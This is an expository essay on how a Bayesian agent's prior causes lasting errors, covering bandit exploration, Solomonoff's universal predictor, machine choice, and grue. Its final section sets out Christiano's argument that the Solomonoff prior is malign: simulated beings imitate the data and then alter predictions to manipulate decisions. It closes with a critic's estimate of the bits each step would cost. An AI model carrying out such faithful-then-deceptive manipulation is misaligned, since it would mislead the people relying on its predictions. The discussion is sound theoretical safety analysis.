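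These payoffs involve no chance, and the trap comes from generalising too early. Someone who opens a blue square and loses a point may conclude that all blue packages are bad and stop opening them. They never lose another point, so the rule appears to work perfectly, but they also never learn that blue packages of other shapes are good. If the four combinations of blue or not and square or not are equally common, the rule "never open blue" earns an average of 0.5 points per package. Opening everything earns the same, and the correct rule, "never open blue squares", earns 0.75.

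Participants' choices mostly followed one feature when they saw results only for the packages they opened, and mostly followed both features when they also saw what the closed packages would have paid. Because the task was the same, the comparison shows that people can learn the two-feature rule if they see the data. Rich and Gureckis report that people fell into the trap even when the experimenters added measures that should have helped them avoid it.

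Unlike the bandit agent's mistake, this one comes partly from a prior, a preference for rules about a single feature. The effect of that preference disappeared with full feedback, but when feedback covered only opened packages, the preference led to choices that kept contrary evidence out of the data. Prior error and data error are harder to separate here than for coins, since a different prior would have led to different data.

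Children seem less likely than adults to stop sampling after early bad luck. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task where this can happen and learned its true structure better, although exploring can lead to losses.

### Patient agents also give up

The bandit agent is short-sighted because it ignores how a try today can improve its later choices. A patient agent counts that benefit. The standard model values a payoff one round from now at $\gamma$ times a payoff today, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is below 1. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, notes that one can read $\gamma$ as the chance of surviving to the next round, so that the agent expects $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ further rounds, or nine when $\gamma=0.9$.

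With $\gamma=0.9$, taking the familiar option forever is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.9), or 4.5. Suppose the first try of the new option has failed, so the estimate is 1/3. Another success would bring the estimate back to 1/2, and staying with the new option from then on would be worth 5. After another failure the agent could still fall back on the familiar option. One more try is therefore worth at least

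$$\tfrac13\,(1+0.9\times5)+\tfrac23\,(0.9\times4.5)\approx4.53,$$

which is slightly more than 4.5, so the patient agent tries again where the short-sighted one quit. After a second failure, though, the same kind of calculation comes out below 4.5 and it stops. Two failures at the start have probability 0.09, and some other unlucky starts make it stop too.

More patience postpones this point but doesn't remove it. After $k$ failures and no successes, one more try costs an average of $0.45-1/(k+2)$ in immediate payoff. Even if that try revealed the new option's true rate, the information could be worth no more than

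$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times\frac{0.55^{\,k+2}}{k+2}.$$

The second factor is the average amount by which the new option beats the familiar one, counting zero when it doesn't, and it shrinks rapidly as failures accumulate. With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent expects 99 more rounds. After five failures, the information from another try is worth at most 0.22, while the try itself has an expected loss of 0.31, so the agent will give up after five failures in a row at the latest. Even if the new option succeeds 70 per cent of the time, about one agent in 400 will fail on all of its first five tries.

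Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, proved the classic version of this result. A shop chooses between two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. Even if it plans perfectly, it has a positive probability of settling on the worse price forever. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof that extends the conclusion to any number of options and to more general payoffs. Economists call the outcome *incomplete learning*.

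An optimal Bayesian agent can fail to learn completely only if it discounts future rewards. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that learning is complete without discounting, and lists the belief that optimal Bayesian rules always learn incompletely among the field's myths. Even with discounting, whether learning is complete depends on the problem. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found that complete learning is optimal in some cases and not in others.

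Giving up can be entirely rational, given the agent's prior and its impatience. After two failures, the agent with $\gamma=0.9$ still gives a probability of about 17 per cent to the new option being the better one. It stops because it has correctly worked out that the expected loss from trying the option again is greater than the expected gain.

An agent that stops sampling after early bad luck will not reconsider. De Lara analyses someone who must repeatedly choose between a long safe path and a short one through grass that may hide a snake. The best strategy has at most two phases, first taking the short path and then avoiding it forever, and the switch can only come right after a snake bite. While the walker avoids the grass, they learn nothing new, so their beliefs and their best choice stay the same. De Lara shows that optimal planning can therefore produce behaviour that looks like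 sticking to habits, overreacting to a vivid event and exaggerating a small danger.

### What extra exploration buys and costs

The simplest remedy is to make the agent try the new option a fixed number of times before it may choose. After ten tries of the 70 per cent option, the agent's estimate will be below 0.45 in only 4.7 per cent of cases. If the new option pays off 20 per cent of the time, the agent loses 2.5 payoffs on average over the ten tries, compared with about 0.4 if it is free to quit. But an agent that has wrongly abandoned the better option loses 2.5 payoffs every ten rounds, so the compulsory tries are worthwhile unless the agent has few rounds left.

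They still leave a small chance of a permanent mistake. An agent that tries the new option at random in one round out of twenty, forever, will get as much data as it needs. But if the option pays off only 20 per cent of the time, the agent keeps losing about 12.5 payoffs per 1,000 rounds to collect data it no longer needs. It does better if the forced tries become rarer without ever stopping. With tries in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes only 20 in a million rounds and loses 5 payoffs in total. However, an agent whose estimate is too low may then wait a long time for the next try that could correct it.

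Other methods adjust the amount of exploration to the evidence. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. After a single failure, the flat-prior agent gives the new option a 30 per cent chance of being better than the familiar one, so it tries the new option again with that probability. Another method adds a bonus to the estimate of any option the agent has rarely tried. Banihashem and colleagues show that a bonus of fixed strength makes permanent failure rarer but can't rule it out, and that the strength has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With good versions of both methods, the total loss grows only logarithmically, which is essentially the best possible.

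A discounting Bayesian wouldn't consider any of this an improvement. The optimal plan already includes every try worth making under the agent's prior, so any further exploration lowers the payoff it expects. The extra tries protect the agent in cases where the plan goes wrong, and someone who doesn't share its prior or its impatience may value that protection more than the agent does.

The people who would benefit from an experiment may also be different from those who take the risk. Customers who read reviews are in effect one long-lived agent, but each customer wants a good product now and gains nothing by testing a doubtful one for later customers. People who make several choices in a row have some reason to experiment, but Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, found that for any fixed number of choices per person, there is still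 a positive probability that the group gives up on the better option.

However, Banihashem and colleagues show that if even a small, steady share of customers are strongly optimistic about products with few reviews, those customers produce enough data to correct everyone else's beliefs. People will also keep trying every option, even though nobody sets out to explore, if their circumstances differ enough that each option looks best to someone and what one person learns carries over to others.

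## Solomonoff's universal predictor and the choice of its machine

The bandit agent ran out of data because of its own choices. An agent that only watches and predicts doesn't have this problem, but it will still be wrong forever if its prior excludes the truth, like the agent that never considered a two-headed coin. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, described a prior that gives nonzero probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express.

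### Building the universal prior

Let the data be a sequence of bits, each 0 or 1. Computers store text, pictures and measurements this way, so the restriction excludes very little.

The hypotheses are programs. A *universal machine* is a computer that can run every program, given unlimited time and memory. It reads a program bit by bit from a tape and prints bits that it can't later change. Infinitely many such machines exist, and each in effect has its own programming language. We pick one and call it $U$.

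If each bit on the tape is set by flipping a fair coin, a given program of $\ell$ bits appears at the start of the tape with probability $2^{-\ell}$, which is its prior weight. A ten-bit program has weight 1/1,024, and an eleven-bit program has half that. The prior favours short programs even though all tapes of the same length are equally likely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains that this is because a short program leaves more of the tape free. Of all possible 100-bit tapes, one in 1,024 begins with a given ten-bit program, since the other 90 bits can be anything.

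The agent then discards every program whose output contradicts the data $x$ and adds up the weights of the rest:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

To avoid double counting, the sum includes only programs that need all their bits to print $x$. The agent's probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that go on to print a 1. This is Bayes' rule with likelihoods of 0 and 1.

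Suppose, for illustration, that a machine had only three programs.

| Output | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 forever | 4 bits | 32/512 |
| 10 repeated forever | 6 bits | 8/512 |
| 101, then 1 forever | 9 bits | 1/512 |

All three programs output 1 as the first bit. For the second bit, the agent gives 1 a probability of 32/41, or 0.78. If the second bit is 0, the agent discards the first program. The other two both output 1 as the third bit. For the fourth, the agent gives 0 a probability of 8/9, because the shorter of the two remaining programs outputs 0 and has eight times the weight of the longer one.

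The prior also covers hypotheses that involve chance. One short program tells $U$ to copy the rest of the tape to its output. The rest of the tape consists of coin flips, so the output behaves like a fair coin. Other programs turn the flips into a biased coin or a model of the weather. If a program of $K$ bits makes $U$ turn coin flips into data with the probabilities $\mu$, then for every data sequence $x$

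$$M(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K}\mu(x),$$

because the tape begins with that program with probability $2^{-K}$ and then produces $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$. The length of the shortest such program, $K(\mu)$, is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the source.

Single strings have a Kolmogorov complexity too. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row, which a one-line program can print, with a random thousand-digit number. A program that prints the random number has to contain the number itself, which takes about 3,300 bits.

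Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the computable hypotheses include essentially every environment science has described. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, replies that considering only computable hypotheses is still a restriction. They leave nothing out only if a computer could have generated all the data nature produces, and it is hard to see how anyone would test that.

### Why no computer can run it

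To calculate $M(x)$, an agent has to know which programs print $x$. It could run them all side by side, adding each program's weight to a total once it has printed $x$. The total would rise towards $M(x)$, but a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might still print $x$ on the next one. No general method can determine which programs will, so the agent would never know how close its total was to $M(x)$.

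Predictions are even harder to approximate, because $M(x1)/M(x)$ is a ratio of two totals whose estimates rise as the agent keeps computing. The agent's estimate of the ratio may move away from the true value before settling. A smaller problem is that some programs stop printing, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every predictor a computer can run fails to learn some computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we calculate the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choose a bit to which it gives at most one half. The predictor then incurs a log loss of at least one bit on every prediction. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it using the predictor's code and a few extra lines. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this failure only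 because no computer can run it.

Rathmanner and Hutter think the predictor is still useful as a gold standard. They compare it to perfect chess, which requires searching every line of play to the end. No computer will ever complete that search, but programs that approximated it beat the world champion.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

Suppose a deterministic program generates the true sequence. At each step the agent predicts the bit that has more of the remaining weight. If the prediction is wrong, the agent must discard programs that hold at least half of that weight. The weights initially add up to at most 1, so at most $2^{-m}$ is left after $m$ mistakes.

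The true program never contradicts the data, so its weight always survives. If it has 20 bits, its weight is $2^{-20}$, which gives

$$2^{-20}\le 2^{-m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\le 20.$$

The agent makes at most 20 mistakes, even if it predicts forever, but the argument puts no limit on when they occur. A sequence may look simple for a million bits and then change, and the agent may make some of its mistakes only then.

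An agent can have few mistakes left to make even when the limit on its total mistakes is high. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one picture whose shortest description takes a million bits, so the limit on mistakes over the whole sequence is about a million. But once the agent has seen the picture, a program needs only a short instruction to copy it, so few mistakes remain. They also give a general limit on future errors, which depends on how much information about the source is missing from the past data.

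Even someone who knows the true probabilities makes mistakes when the source is random, so we have to compare the agent's probabilities with the true ones. Let $a_t$ be the true probability that bit $t$ is a 1, given the bits before it, and let $b_t$ be the agent's. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) sets out the main argument for Bayesian predictors in general.

It starts from the inequality $M(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, a property called *dominance*. Taking logarithms shows that for every data sequence

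$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)}\le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

Both $\mu(x)$ and $M(x)$ are products of the probabilities of successive bits. The logarithm of their ratio is therefore a sum with one term for each prediction. Averaged over data from the true source, each term becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $d_t$ between the true probabilities for the next bit and the agent's. So for any number of predictions $n$,

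$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb E[d_t]\le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

Pinsker's inequality turns divergences into ordinary errors. For a single bit it reads $2(a_t-b_t)^2\le d_t$, which gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb E\big[(a_t-b_t)^2\big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $n$. For a 20-bit source it is about 6.9, so on average at most 77 of the agent's probabilities are ever off by 0.3 or more, and at most 693 by 0.1 or more. The typical error is at most 0.083 over the first 1,000 predictions and at most 0.0026 over the first million.

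For an agent that only predicts, and whose data come from a computable source, prior error is therefore like a finite debt. The agent may have to pay it early or late, but the total is fixed in advance. This is the same limit as for any Bayesian agent that gives the truth some prior probability, and the universal prior extends it to every computable truth at once. (Agents that act get no such guarantee, because their choices can keep them from ever seeing the evidence that would correct them.)

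The universal predictor also does well compared with computable predictors when the source isn't computable. A coin's chance of heads could easily be an uncomputable number, since most real numbers are. But Agent B's flat-prior predictions follow a simple formula for any coin. If that formula takes 100 bits to program, the universal predictor's total log loss exceeds B's by at most 100 bits on every possible sequence. The same holds for any other computable predictor, with the length of its program in place of 100. Sterkenburg notes that this result needs no assumption about where the data come from.

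### Changing the machine

All these limits depend on $U$, because a program's length depends on the language. Let $V$ be another universal machine. Since $V$ can run every program, it can run a translator that makes it behave like $U$. If the translator has $c$ bits, then putting it in front of any program for $U$ gives a program for $V$ with the same output, so

$$K_V(\mu)\le K_U(\mu)+c.$$

This is the *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. The constant $c$ depends on the two machines but not on the source. Switching from $U$ to $V$ raises the limit on mistakes by at most $c$, however long the agent predicts.

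Some very strange machines do little harm. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes a machine that prints a fixed string of a million random bits whenever its program starts with 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. The string has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on the ordinary machine and more than one half on the strange one. But the translator from the ordinary machine to the strange one is the single bit 1, so the limit on an agent's mistakes is only one higher with the strange machine. The agent expects the million-bit string at first and drops that expectation as soon as a bit differs.

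A machine does more harm if its translator is long. Suppose the true sequence has a 30-bit program on $U$, and $V$'s shortest translator has 200 bits. An agent that uses $V$ will then make at most 230 mistakes. Over 100 predictions, this guarantees nothing, since the agent can't be wrong more than 100 times anyway. With a random source of the same complexity, the limit on the total squared error would be about 80, while an agent that answered "one half" every time would never exceed 25 over the same 100 predictions.

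The agent may make fewer mistakes than the limit of 230, but one can build a machine on which it makes nearly that many. One such machine, $V$, counts the zeros at the start of its tape. If a 1 comes after $k$ zeros, with $k$ below 200, $V$ prints the first $k$ bits of the true sequence, then the opposite of the next bit, then zeros forever. If $V$ reads 200 zeros, it runs whatever follows as $U$ would.

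$V$ is universal, with 200 zeros as its translator. Half of all tapes begin with 1 and produce the wrong first bit. The agent discards them when it sees the true bit, but half of the remaining tapes begin with 01 and produce the wrong second bit. This continues for 200 bits. The agent is wrong every time because slightly less than half of the remaining weight is on the right bit, since some programs that follow the 200 zeros also fail.

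This agent gets all of its first 100 predictions wrong. With $U$ it would make at most 30 mistakes on the same data, so at least 70 of the 100 mistakes are prior error.

Suppose an agent uses $U$ but faces a sequence whose shortest program on $U$ has 230 bits. It can also be wrong 100 times out of 100, and the natural explanation is that a complicated truth takes more data to learn. Judged by their errors alone, the two agents look the same. Both would also pass the unlimited-data test, since neither can make more than 230 mistakes.

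Comparing priors on equal data is also not enough to tell whether an error comes from the prior or from too little data. For any sequence with a 230-bit program on $U$, another machine prints the sequence after reading a single bit, and an agent using that machine would have done far better. Attributing the error to the data in this case and to the machine in the other requires some reason to regard $U$ as sensible and its rivals as contrived.

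### Is the choice harmless?

Researchers in algorithmic information theory usually avoid the question of which machine to use. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes them as treating the choice as largely insignificant and proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. For example, an agent that sees only 1s approaches certainty that the next symbol will be a 1, whichever machine it uses. But no such theorem can specify how many 1s are enough for the agent to expect another, because for any number, some machine makes the agent expect a 0 after that many 1s.

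Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short record and any continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They call such machines pathological and compare them to a computer with an arbitrary long number built into its hardware. They recommend using a *natural* machine instead, one with no such extreme bias. They count a machine as natural if it has a short translator on a reference machine that everyone accepts. They also assume that any two natural machines have short translators for each other, so the choice between them hardly matters.

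They admit that there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one for this purpose would be circular. "Short" is also vague. Hutter says that the constant is of reasonable size for natural machines, and counts a length of 100 as reasonable. That is small compared with a lifetime of data, but a 100-bit translator removes the guarantee for an agent that makes 100 predictions.

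Their better reply is that real agents start with some knowledge. We could put everything already known, perhaps all of science, before the sequence to be predicted. With such a long record, the agent would make most of the mistakes due to its machine before its first new prediction. An agent using $V$ that first read a library would discard $V$'s 200 families of bad programs within the first few pages.

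This helps a great deal if someone fixes the machine before seeing the data. It doesn't help if the choice of machine may depend on the record, because a machine can behave normally throughout the library and mislead the agent right after it. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about the invariance theorem. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit disappears as the sequence grows, but for a fixed sequence, we can choose two machines on which its complexities differ by as much as we like.

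Rathmanner and Hutter also concede that other methods may do better on short sequences and specific problems. So both sides largely agree about the mathematics, but they disagree about whether a machine like $V$ is a curiosity that no one would choose or a sign that the theory doesn't solve the problem of choosing a prior.

### What the preference for short programs adds

Solomonoff's prior seems to do more than list many hypotheses. It gives more weight to simple ones, and the error bounds show that its predictions approach the truth. Some authors have taken this as a proof of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

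Sterkenburg (2016) argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that the proof fails. His argument relies on a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. A source is *effective* if a computer can approximate its probabilities from below, as it can approximate $M(x)$. One can build a Bayesian predictor by listing all effective sources and giving each a positive weight, using any rule that is itself effective. The theorem shows that the predictors built this way are exactly those that Solomonoff's method produces when one varies the universal machine. Choosing a machine is therefore the same as choosing a prior over effective sources.

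The guarantee then follows from the limit on total loss that holds for every Bayesian agent that gives the truth some weight, whether or not its weights favour simplicity. The machine $V$, for example, gives half its weight to programs that get the first bit wrong, which is not a preference for simplicity, yet its predictions also converge. The argument shows only that the agent will succeed if the source is effective.

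Defenders of the universal prior can argue that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, because the weights of infinitely many hypotheses must add up to at most 1, so any prior has to give most of them very little. Rathmanner and Hutter add that any other reasonable prior gives error bounds that are approximately the same as the universal prior's, or weaker. "Approximately" here means up to a constant, which can determine the outcome when the record is short. A preference for short programs lowers the limit on mistakes when the truth has a short program on the chosen machine. Whether truths tend to have short programs on that machine depends on the world, and neither the invariance theorem nor the error bounds establish that they do.

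According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff long considered the predictor's dependence on a machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. In his later writings, up to 2009, he saw the choice of machine as subjective and treated it as a way to put prior information into the predictor.

Sterkenburg's 2016 paper ends more hopefully, by suggesting that we treat effectiveness as a limit on us instead of on nature. If every prediction method people can use is effective, then a predictor that does nearly as well as every effective method is as good as anyone could hope for. In 2026, however, Sterkenburg concludes that this doesn't work either. The universal predictor isn't itself effective, because the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$ is harder to approximate than $M(x)$. If we widen the definition of a usable method to include this predictor, Putnam's argument applies again, since the wider class also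 has no member that does as well as all the others.

### Convergence or computability

The two standard objections to the universal predictor are that it depends on the choice of machine and that no computer can run it. The standard answer to the first is that the dependence fades as data accumulate. For some constant $c$, each universal prior gives any sequence at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that another gives it, which is enough for the theorem on merging opinions to apply. The standard answer to the second is that a computer can approximate the predictor, for example by giving each program a limited number of steps.

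The philosopher Sven Neth has argued that these answers conflict. Sterkenburg, who discusses the resulting dilemma, agrees that two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions. They can differ because, by Putnam's construction, every computable approximation has a sequence that it fails to learn, and a different approximation may learn that sequence easily.

Suppose agents P and Q use two such approximations, and the data follow the sequence that defeats P. P loses at least one bit on every prediction forever. If Q gives the sequence a weight of $2^{-50}$, it loses at most 50 bits in total. P's predictions will never come to match Q's, so the choice between them matters however much data arrives. A defender of Solomonoff must therefore give up either the guaranteed agreement or a usable predictor.

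An agent that approximates Solomonoff's predictor acts on the probabilities it has calculated. One could object that these only estimate its real probabilities, which remain Solomonoff's, but it is hard to see why those uncomputable values would belong to the agent.

The dilemma is less serious for everyday prediction than it sounds. A sequence that defeats P goes against P's prediction at every step, and there is little reason to expect such a sequence unless it comes from an opponent who knows P's code. A good approximation can also be useful without being universal. Rathmanner and Hutter describe *context tree weighting*, a method that considers every rule in a large family of rules for predicting the next bit from the last few. It weights each rule by the length of its description and computes the exact weighted average efficiently. It compresses data well, although its hypothesis class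 is a tiny part of Solomonoff's.

A prediction method is good when its assumptions suit the data, but the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor doesn't specify which assumptions to make. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation if the universal machine is chosen to suit it. One can design a universal machine on which that method is the only program to produce anything within the time allowed. The advice therefore gives no reason to prefer one method over another until someone has chosen a machine.

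### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to find a mathematical reason to prefer some machines. The idea is that unnatural machines may in general be the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate. For example, the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the strange one with a million-bit string built in, while the strange machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one.

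To measure how natural a universal machine is, Müller has machines simulate one another at random. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it processes further input as some other machine would, so the bit in effect switches it to that machine. Repeating this gives a random walk among universal machines. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share could serve as the machine's natural weight, and a weighted average over all machines would give a prior that did not depend on the choice of machine.

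Müller proves that no such stable shares exist for the set of all machines. There is an endless chain of universal machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain, so a walk that enters it may never leave.

The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but Müller shows that there is no natural way to choose the set either. If the outputs of every machine in such a set are renamed by a computable rule that swaps simple strings with complicated ones, the machines still imitate one another exactly as before. The method therefore works equally well for the renamed set, but it counts different strings as simple. Müller argues that the same ambiguity will prevent any other attempt from removing the dependence on a machine.

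This is strong evidence against a purely mathematical definition of a natural machine, since we can't tell from the relations between machines what their output strings stand for. Knowledge of the world might still favour some machines. We have good reasons to avoid a computer with a million random digits built in, but those reasons come from experience with computers and data, which is the kind of knowledge a universal prior was supposed to do without.

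Another idea is to put a prior over all the universal machines and update it on data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies an agent that does this with a collection of separate sequences. The agent learns which machines suit the collection, and its average excess error per sequence falls towards zero as the collection grows. But Young also proves that averaging over machines gives the same class of predictors as choosing a single machine. The agent's initial weights on the machines therefore amount to a choice of machine, and a poor choice can again make the error limit arbitrarily large.

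Ebtekar and colleagues propose that everyone adopt one simple reference machine as a *Schelling point*, a choice people can converge on because they expect others to make it too. People could still write programs in their favourite languages, but each language's translator would count as part of its user's background knowledge, and the error bounds would explicitly include its influence. If several machines are already common knowledge, the reference machine can include a short pointer to each.

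Agreeing on a machine in advance would stop people from choosing one after seeing the data, which is how the worst examples arise, and would give everyone the same constants. But the truth about a particular problem might still have no short program on the agreed machine, so an agent with only 100 observations could still have a limit of 230 mistakes.

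## Hypotheses that match all the data so far and then differ

A universal predictor may make some of its mistakes very late, because the programs that fit the data always include some that make the same predictions as the true law for a long time and then make different ones.

Let T be the law "the sun rises every day", and let R be "the sun rises every day before day 10,000 and never again". Until day 10,000, both hypotheses give every observation a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between them:

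$$\frac{P(R\mid d)}{P(T\mid d)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(T)}$$

With Solomonoff's prior, R's program must contain T's program, plus an instruction to switch and the number 10,000. Writing a number $n$ so that the machine can tell where it ends takes about $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, which is about 21 bits for 10,000. If the instruction takes nine more bits, R's program is 30 bits longer than T's. R's weight relative to T is therefore $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion, both on the first day and on day 9,999.

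Now suppose that T is true, but an agent starts with a probability of 99 per cent for R and 1 per cent for T. After 9,999 sunrises its probabilities are unchanged. It predicts day 10,000 wrongly and makes no mistakes after that. A better prior would have avoided the mistake on the same data, so this is a prior error, even though a single observation, the one on day 10,000, is enough to remove it.

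Other kinds of data can help if the rival hypothesis includes a cause. A candle burns steadily until it runs out, and anyone who has watched other candles can predict this. Astronomers expect the sun to stop shining one day because of what they know about other stars. R includes no cause and makes no predictions about anything else, so no data from before day 10,000 can count against it.

There is a rival like R for every later day, and each sunrise eliminates one of them. With the same coding of numbers, T has about 2.3 million times the weight of the rival that switches the next day after 100 days of sunrises, and about 200 billion times after a million days. But T's weight relative to all the rivals that switch later, combined, grows only from about 5,000 times to about 15,000 times. The agent quickly becomes very sure about tomorrow, but its confidence that the law will hold forever grows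 extremely slowly.

### Green and grue

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented property, *grue*, to show that we can't tell from the form of an argument which patterns to project into the future. He called a thing grue if someone examines it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the data equally well. But they disagree about the color of emeralds first examined after that time.

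A preference for short programs favors "green" over Goodman's "grue" only in some languages. In English, "grue" takes longer to define because its definition needs a date. For someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it), "green" would be the longer description, because they would define it as "grue before the date and bleen after it".

The same thing can happen with universal machines. Let 1 stand for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one, and let $U$ be an ordinary universal machine. Let $G$ be a machine that runs every program as $U$ would, but reverses each output bit from the 10,000th on. $G$ is also universal, because a program can cancel the reversal by reversing those bits itself first, which makes it about 30 bits longer. An agent that uses $G$ makes the same predictions about the first 9,999 emeralds as one that uses $U$, whatever their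 colours, so past success gives no reason to prefer either agent. If the first 9,999 emeralds are green, the $U$ agent is nearly certain that the next one will be green, and the $G$ agent is just as certain that it will be blue.

The $G$ and $U$ agents eventually converge, like the universal priors that Sven Neth discusses in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), because the limit on the $G$ agent's mistakes is only about 30 higher than the $U$ agent's. But they agree perfectly for 9,999 steps and then disagree completely before they start to converge again. Agreement so far is therefore a poor sign that two priors have finished converging.

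So a simplicity prior answers Goodman's question only after someone has chosen a language, and that choice raises the question again. Agreeing on a reference machine in advance would settle the choice by convention. On what Sterkenburg describes as the Bayesian establishment's view, a prior expresses inductive assumptions that have no absolute justification, and the preference for "green" is one of them. Goodman's own answer similarly did not rest on logic. He favoured "green" because people have a long history of using it in successful predictions.

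### Few mistakes, unlimited losses

Yudkowsky has argued that an agent needs very little faith to get induction started. It only has to give "induction works" a prior probability that isn't absurdly small. (He asks for faith in one other thing, a claim about infinite ordinals that he uses to ground mathematics.)

Suppose an agent gives Solomonoff's predictor a prior probability of $2^{-100}$ and gives the rest to the hypothesis that the data are fair coin flips. If a 20-bit program generates the data, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 20 bits in total, while the coin hypothesis loses one bit on every observation. After at most 120 observations, the predictor is as probable as the coin hypothesis, and from then on its odds roughly double with each observation.

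In the discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, a reader objected that this doesn't work against a hypothesis like R, which predicts just as well as T until the changeover. Yudkowsky replied that an agent with most of its probability on one changeover day still behaves inductively on almost all the days before it, and so makes few mistakes. By that standard, the agent with 99 per cent on R does very well. It gave the truth a probability of 1 per cent, so its total log loss can't exceed 6.7 bits.

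The computer engineer Wei Dai answered that a single mistake can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Dai imagined someone who is 99 per cent sure that God will send everyone who ever lived to hell on 1 January 2050 unless that person enters a monastery and cuts off all contact with the world. The believer gives up everything else they could have done, and no evidence will correct them until 2050. Yudkowsky accepted that if an agent's welfare counts as well as its accuracy, the agent must also avoid especially harmful mistakes.

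Dai's example also shows that the harm can begin long before the changeover, because the believer acts for decades on a single false prediction about one day.

A prior that leads to fewer mistakes can still lead to larger losses. Suppose an agent loses one unit for a wrong prediction on any day except day 10,000, when it loses a million. One agent starts with 99 per cent on R, makes its only mistake on day 10,000 and loses a million units. Another has to learn the law from scratch, makes 20 mistakes in its first 100 days and loses 20 units. A limit on the number of mistakes limits the total loss only if the loss from each mistake is also limited.

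Even a rival hypothesis with a tiny prior probability can affect a decision if the stakes are high enough. If R has a probability of one in a billion, it is worth giving up one unit to protect against R when the agent would otherwise lose more than about a billion units if R were true. If possible losses have no upper limit, a simplicity prior can't guarantee that an agent may safely ignore such rivals.

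### Short programs with people in them

So far the rival has been T with an exception added, which makes it longer than T. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued from several premises that some rivals may be shorter than the program that straightforwardly describes the data. If so, the universal prior would give them more weight.

1. Someone feeds data, for example from a camera, to a universal predictor and bases an important decision on the result.
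2. The honest program for those data is long. It must contain the laws of physics and also specify one particular camera on one particular planet.
3. Some very short programs describe large universes with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves. It doesn't matter how long such a program has to run, because the universal prior counts only its length.
4. Some of the inhabitants discover that their universe is a short program, and want to influence decisions in other universes where people use the universal prior.
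5. They work out what data those people feed to their predictors and reproduce the data somewhere in their own universe where a short program could read them off. They copy faithfully until an important decision depends on the prediction, and then they change the next bits to suit themselves.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) supports the third premise with Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules for switching grid cells on and off produce very complicated behaviour. The program doesn't have to specify its inhabitants' plans, because those plans arise from its simple rules, as human plans arise from physics.

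The inhabitants also have an advantage in choosing what to copy. An honest program must distinguish the camera from everything else in its universe that could produce a string of bits, and nearly all of those strings are useless. The inhabitants aim only at the few strings that matter to important decisions, which saves the bits the honest program needs to exclude the rest.

*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the inhabitants couldn't carry out such a plan. They live in the machine's working memory, and the machine never reads back what it has printed, so they can't learn from observation which part of their universe it prints. For every program that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally short program prints a 0 in the same situation.

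Christiano replied there that the honest program faces the same difficulty, since its universe also needs a rule for reading the camera's data, which is probably very complicated. The inhabitants only need to control some place that a simpler rule would read. They could try many at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or by controlling the highest-energy events in their universe. If they made the attempt with a probability of only 1 per cent, the penalty would be just seven bits.

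The critic then estimated how many bits each step would need. The ranges are 50 per cent intervals for what the critic's estimate would be after another hour of thought.

| Step | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The machine has not yet started printing | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess correctly how to control what it prints | 40 bits | 18–150 |
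| They decide to copy data that matter to important decisions | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive later | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| **Total for the manipulators** | **96 bits** | |
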